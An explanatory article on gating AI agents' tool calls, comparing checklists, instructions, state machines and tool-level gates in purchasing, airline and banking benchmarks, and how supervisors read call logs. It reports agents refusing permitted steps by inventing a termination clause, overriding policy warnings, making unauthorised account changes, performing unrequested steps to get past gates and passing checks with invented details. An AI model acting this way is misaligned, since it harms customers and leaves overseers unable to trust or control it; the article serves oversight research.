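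Waiting has no penalty in these experiments because the next finding arrives at the following turn anyway, but in a hospital it can mean another test or later treatment. The two timing errors weight every turn equally, although a day's delay matters more for appendicitis than for gradual hearing loss. Natural Gate also left up to a fifth of the affected cases unanswered, depending on the model.

An ordinary model that decides after each finding already needs about one call per turn. EVD-Harness uses more computing because it also compares diagnoses, includes reference pages in each prompt, makes a witness call for every proposal and sometimes makes another call to repair citations.

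*Safe to Stop?* (2026) sets the balance between errors and delay in advance. Its controller can stop with a diagnosis, continue or defer the case. The developers fix its rule, then use a separate set of cases to test the error rate among its diagnoses and whether it handles at least a minimum share of cases on its own. The minimum share prevents a controller from looking safe by deferring nearly everything. The guarantee applies to a population of similar cases and does not establish that the evidence was sufficient for any particular patient.

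The insurer could test its own gate this way on past claims. It would set a maximum rate of wrong decisions and a minimum share of claims to settle without a person, then check whether the gate met both. A supervisor could also read the log to see which document had arrived when the gate opened and which passages the witness had cited.

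## Tool calls refused until earlier steps are done

A gate on a tool call can often depend on a fact that software can look up, such as whether the system has opened the plumber's report, whereas gating a diagnosis requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Zhang, Kweon and Han measured how much a gate on tool calls adds to showing the model a checklist or giving it an instruction each turn.

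### One record at four strengths

In one test, a model manages a purchasing project using a brief that lists the steps and their prerequisites. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes the plan. Each request has a new work-order number, and the model books a step by writing a line with that number and the step's code. Some of the user's messages are traps, such as asking for a step too early or mentioning a finished step without asking the model to redo it. A run succeeds only if the model makes every booking it should and no others.

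Software outside the model records which steps are done, blocked or cancelled. It marks a step as done only after a valid booking, regardless of what the model writes about its progress. In the first and weakest condition, the model has only the brief and the conversation. In the second, every message also includes an accurate checklist. In the third, another call identifies which step the user means, and the software adds an instruction about that step, such as not to redo it. In the fourth, the model gets the same instruction, and a gate rejects any booking that conflicts with the record.

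The table gives the share of successful runs on ten-step projects, with 128 runs per condition:

| What the model received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, both models improved with each stronger method, and the gate almost eliminated the difference between the two models. The scoring exaggerates some gaps because it counts a booking line even when the model quotes it while refusing. When Zhang and colleagues ignored such lines, Qwen3-235B's success without reasoning rose to 79% with the checklist and 90% with instructions. The gate still scored 98%, but its lead over instructions was no longer statistically significant.

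### Repeating a step that the checklist marks as done

In one conversation, the user asked for an insurance certificate at turn 15, and the model booked it. At turn 20, the user mentioned the delivery insurance again with a new work-order number but did not ask for a redo. The model should have confirmed the earlier booking. With only the transcript, it booked the certificate again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already marked as done but still booked the certificate again. With the instruction, it pointed to the earlier booking and did nothing more. With the gate, it also made no new booking, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

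The researchers replayed 248 such turns, changing one thing at a time, to find out why an accurate checklist failed. Qwen3-235B repeated the finished step 21% of the time with the transcript, 10% with a checklist in the user's message and 1% with an instruction in that message. Moving the checklist to the system prompt removed its benefit. Erasing the model's earlier booking from the conversation raised the repeat rate to 79%, so the model evidently relied on its own booking lines to tell what it had finished.

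When the model repeated a step, it usually didn't mention that the step was done. It confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether the step was still needed. In 58 of its 103 repeats, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B instead stated that the step was done and that it would make no new booking, then wrote the booking line anyway. This fault nearly disappeared when the model had to call a tool instead of writing a line of text, so it may not matter much in real systems.

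### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before each turn raised Qwen3-235B's success rate with the transcript from 38% to 80%, and the gate no longer did significantly better than instructions. On denser 15-step projects, the success rate with reasoning was only 63% for the transcript, compared with 88% for the checklist, 95% for instructions and 93% for the gate.

The improvement depended on a sentence in the brief specifying that each step is performed once. In an earlier version of the test without that sentence, the reasoning model succeeded in only 29% of ten-step runs with the transcript. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded with reasoning in 16 of 32 runs without the sentence and in all 32 with it. Reasoning helped the models apply the rule when it was given, but they didn't reliably infer it when it was missing.

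Most of the gate's remaining failures were steps that the model should have booked but didn't, which a gate cannot correct. Some of these failures came from the reasoning itself. In nine cases, the reasoning model invented a clause stating that the project had been terminated and cited it to decline a permitted step.

### When the record is wrong

A gate that doesn't use the model's judgment depends entirely on its own record. The researchers introduced random errors into that record, such as marking an unfinished step as done. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per run, and to 41% with about two. Much of this drop came from the model following a wrong instruction, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

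The gate also depends on identifying which step each request refers to. When another model reworded the user's requests, the call that identifies the step still matched about 98% of them correctly, but success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate (64 runs) and from 92% to 58% with instructions. The transcript and checklist results barely changed. A single wrong match can cause the model to be told that an unfinished step is done.

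The insurer's gate would need less interpretation, because it could use file identifiers to check whether the system has opened all four documents. To check whether the customer has accepted the settlement, someone or something would have to interpret a message, and the gate would rely on that interpretation even if it was wrong.

### Airline bookings and a simulated week

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gate on two benchmarks built by others. The first, the airline part of τ²-bench, has an agent change bookings for simulated customers under a written policy. The booking tools don't enforce the whole policy, so an agent can cancel a ticket that the policy says it cannot cancel. A model compiled the policy into 16 rules, and the gate checked each proposed change against those rules and the database. These are results for Qwen3-235B, with 100 runs per condition:

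| Use of the compiled rules | Successful runs | Completed changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Refusal that the agent can override by repeating the call | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

Success rates did not differ clearly among the three ways of using the rules, but only the gate stopped every change that broke a compiled rule. Agents overrode eight warnings, typically under pressure from the simulated customer. One agent noted the warning, then cancelled the booking as a goodwill gesture. For Qwen3.6-35B, the gate made no clear difference to success (73.0% without it and 75.5% with it), because the model attempted rule-breaking changes in only 7 of 200 runs. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in permitted changes, which these rules could not detect.

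In the second benchmark, PM-Bench, the agent goes through a simulated week and has to notice when each of 81 intentions falls due. The cue may be a phrase in a story, a clock reading or a hidden condition. A database lookup can't determine whether a phrase in a story is the right cue, so a model has to judge. Scores range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and mistaken actions. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the transcript and 0.72 with a checklist, but only 0.55 with a gate that enforced the model's judgement about cues. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, and about 17 of those were due. Qwen3-235B also did best with the checklist.

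### A state machine that agents could bypass

Some developers control the whole conversation instead of single actions. They use a state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of phases by rule. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues tested one on 97 banking tasks in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026). Its main phases are greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. In each phase, the model receives a specific instruction and can use only some of the tools. The program also puts the customer's requests in order and limits retries. If it reaches the execution phase before the customer's identity has been verified, it returns to verification.

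The table compares this with the same models without a state machine, when the prompt contained all the documents needed for the task. An unauthorised change is one the agent made before a successful identity check.

| Model | Success: alone → state machine | Tasks with an unauthorised change: alone → state machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2% → 20.0% | 4.3% → 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7% → 38.8% | 4.3% → 1.2% |
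| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% → 14.7% | 3.1% → 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% → 5.3% | 41.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% → 18.8% | 10.4% → 5.2% |

Success fell significantly for every model except Qwen3.5-Flash. One likely cause is that the models filled in the details of changes less accurately. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of changes with correct details fell from 51.5% to 16.7%. When the models had to search for the documents themselves, success was low with or without the state machine, and using it lowered success significantly only for DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

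The state machine significantly reduced unauthorised changes only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Written guidance in the prompt reduced that model's rate to 15.6%, which was not significantly different from the 11.7% with the state machine. With document search, DeepSeek-v4-Flash made unauthorised changes in six tasks where it had made none without it.

A check written in ordinary code failed to stop these changes because it controlled the phase rather than the tools. The program infers the phase from the conversation. If it wrongly labels the conversation as only a request for information, or as finished, it doesn't check for verification, and the agent may still be able to change an account.

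### The same condition on the tools themselves

Lim and colleagues then removed the phases and kept one rule. Software intercepted every call that would change an account, and replaced it with a request to verify the customer if no successful identity check had come first. They tested this on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with all the documents in the prompt:

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Success | Cost per task |
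|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check on the tools | 0.0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

None of the 467 calls that changed an account came before verification. The rule guarantees this if it checks every such call, so it is more informative that success did not fall. The cost more than doubled, partly because enforcing the check made some conversations longer.

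The test covered only one model, with one attempt per task, and that model had rarely broken the rule to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 breaks the rule in two fifths of tasks, so testing it would have shown how often a model with that many violations can recover from a refusal. The number of violations also depends on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised changes in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini played the customer, and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did.

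The insurer should therefore attach the condition to the payment tool and have the tool look up which documents the system has opened. This check doesn't depend on whether the claim is in an "assessment phase", which a program tracking phases could misjudge.

### One gate with most of the benefit

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put several narrow gates on the tools in the same airline benchmark. Without the gates, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database wrong although no tool had reported an error. Four gates raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

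They then checked each refusal against the benchmark's reference solution. A refusal was correct if the reference solution also avoided the refused change. They also removed the gates one at a time from a set of five, which included one that they left out of the main test:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 100% | −2 |
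| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Limits on basic economy tickets | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Keep the number of passengers fixed | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. It made the most refusals, all of them correct, and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But the drop was only 2 points, far less than the total gain of about 12, so the removal test does not show exactly how much each gate contributed. Some of the benefit may also come from the reason included with each refusal, which helps the agent replan.

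Only the second gate in the table enforces an order of steps, and removing it raised success slightly. The cancellation gate checks the booking against the policy directly, without testing whether the agent has looked at the booking. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Because the gate doesn't rely on what the customer says, runs with it solved the task 16 times out of 16, while runs without it solved the task at most once in 16.

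Gates did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. In a retail version of the benchmark, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. A refusal also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted way to proceed. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

### A completed check and a considered result

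The insurer's gate can confirm that the system opened all four documents, but not that the model considered them. Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case, a simple program that books whatever the user asks for. It succeeded in every run behind a gate with a fully correct record, so a system can take its actions in perfect order without reasoning.

A model can also complete the required steps just to get past the gate. In a version of the purchasing test with real tools, when Qwen3.6-35B was asked for a step whose prerequisites were unfinished, it carried out the prerequisites unasked and then did the step. The gate allowed each call because the order was correct. This stopped when a stricter gate also refused steps the user had not requested. The insurer's model could do much the same by opening the remaining documents in quick succession and requesting the payment again.

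*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested whether agents respond to what their checks return. It ran three agents on 43 cases, each with one decisive record made unavailable. The agents still acted in about half of the runs, though less often than when the record was available. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that should have returned the record, though perhaps not always before acting. A gate that required only a call to that tool could have let many of these actions through.

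Even a correct judgement about a result may not affect what the agent does next. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents recognised that their searches were returning nothing useful but went on searching. After stating this five times in a row, the open models stopped searching and answered on at most 0.4% of questions, except Qwen3-32B, which did so on 6%. Every model tested stopped in response to these judgements only when the software enforced it.

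A gate can require more than an earlier call. The banking rule required the identity check to succeed, and *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a gate for in-car assistants that identifies the observation a rule depends on and requires it before allowing the action. Agents can still meet a condition improperly, and *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports some that passed an identity check with invented details. More generally, *VReAct* (2026) notes that a fixed check gives consistent verdicts but passes any error that its rule does not describe.

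### What the log of calls and refusals shows

Here is an invented log from the insurer's system:

| Time | Requested call | Gate's response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Open claim form | Allowed |
| 10:02:14 | Pay claim | Refused, three documents unopened |
| 10:02:16 | Open policy | Allowed |
| 10:02:16 | Open builder's estimate | Allowed |
| 10:02:17 | Open plumber's report | Allowed |
| 10:02:19 | Pay claim | Allowed |

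A supervisor can verify from this that the system opened every document before it paid. The refused call also shows that the model tried to pay after reading only the claim form, which the final outcome would hide. This is some evidence of early commitment, and it requires no access to the model's reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the later documents, since it could have reconsidered and reached the same conclusion. Without the second line, the supervisor would know less about when the model decided, because a model can settle on "pay" and still wait to request it.

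Code can check much of such a log. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test for voice agents, checks each recorded call for any use of an account tool before verification. Its checker infers changes to the account from the recorded tool results, so a missing or misplaced result can lead to wrong inferences. The insurer should compare the log with its payment system's records.

A log can also help check an answer's content. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that must cite the tool results behind each reported value. The verifier checks that each cited result exists, belongs to the task, came from a successful call and covers the right subject and dates. It then repeats the calculation and compares the values. For the insurer, such a verifier could confirm that the amount paid matches the builder's estimate, but not that the damage was sudden.

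These checks work only if the log records what the software did rather than what the agent reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replayed 336 recorded runs under two rules for ending a session. 114 runs ended correctly under the rule that relied on the agent's own progress markers, compared with 164 under the rule that relied on the observed state of the task. A log of completed actions can also be used to repair a damaged record. In the experiment with deliberate errors, Zhang and colleagues found that rebuilding the list of finished steps from accepted bookings would have restored the right decision in at least 97% of the affected cases.

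A refusal may not be visible in the conversation. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused bookings looked like completed work in the transcript, because the model received the refusal only on the next turn. Returning the refusal within the same turn eliminated the problem without lowering success. An absence of refusals can also mislead a supervisor, because the gates built by Reddy and colleagues allow a call if the gate itself crashes. The supervisor therefore has to read the log of gate errors too. For payments, the insurer may prefer a gate that blocks the call when the gate fails.

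The insurer could also test the gate by comparing its refusals with past claims that were handled correctly. This could reveal a rule like the baggage gate, which was wrong 95% of the time. To test whether the model uses the documents, the insurer would still have to change the contents of one and run the claim again.
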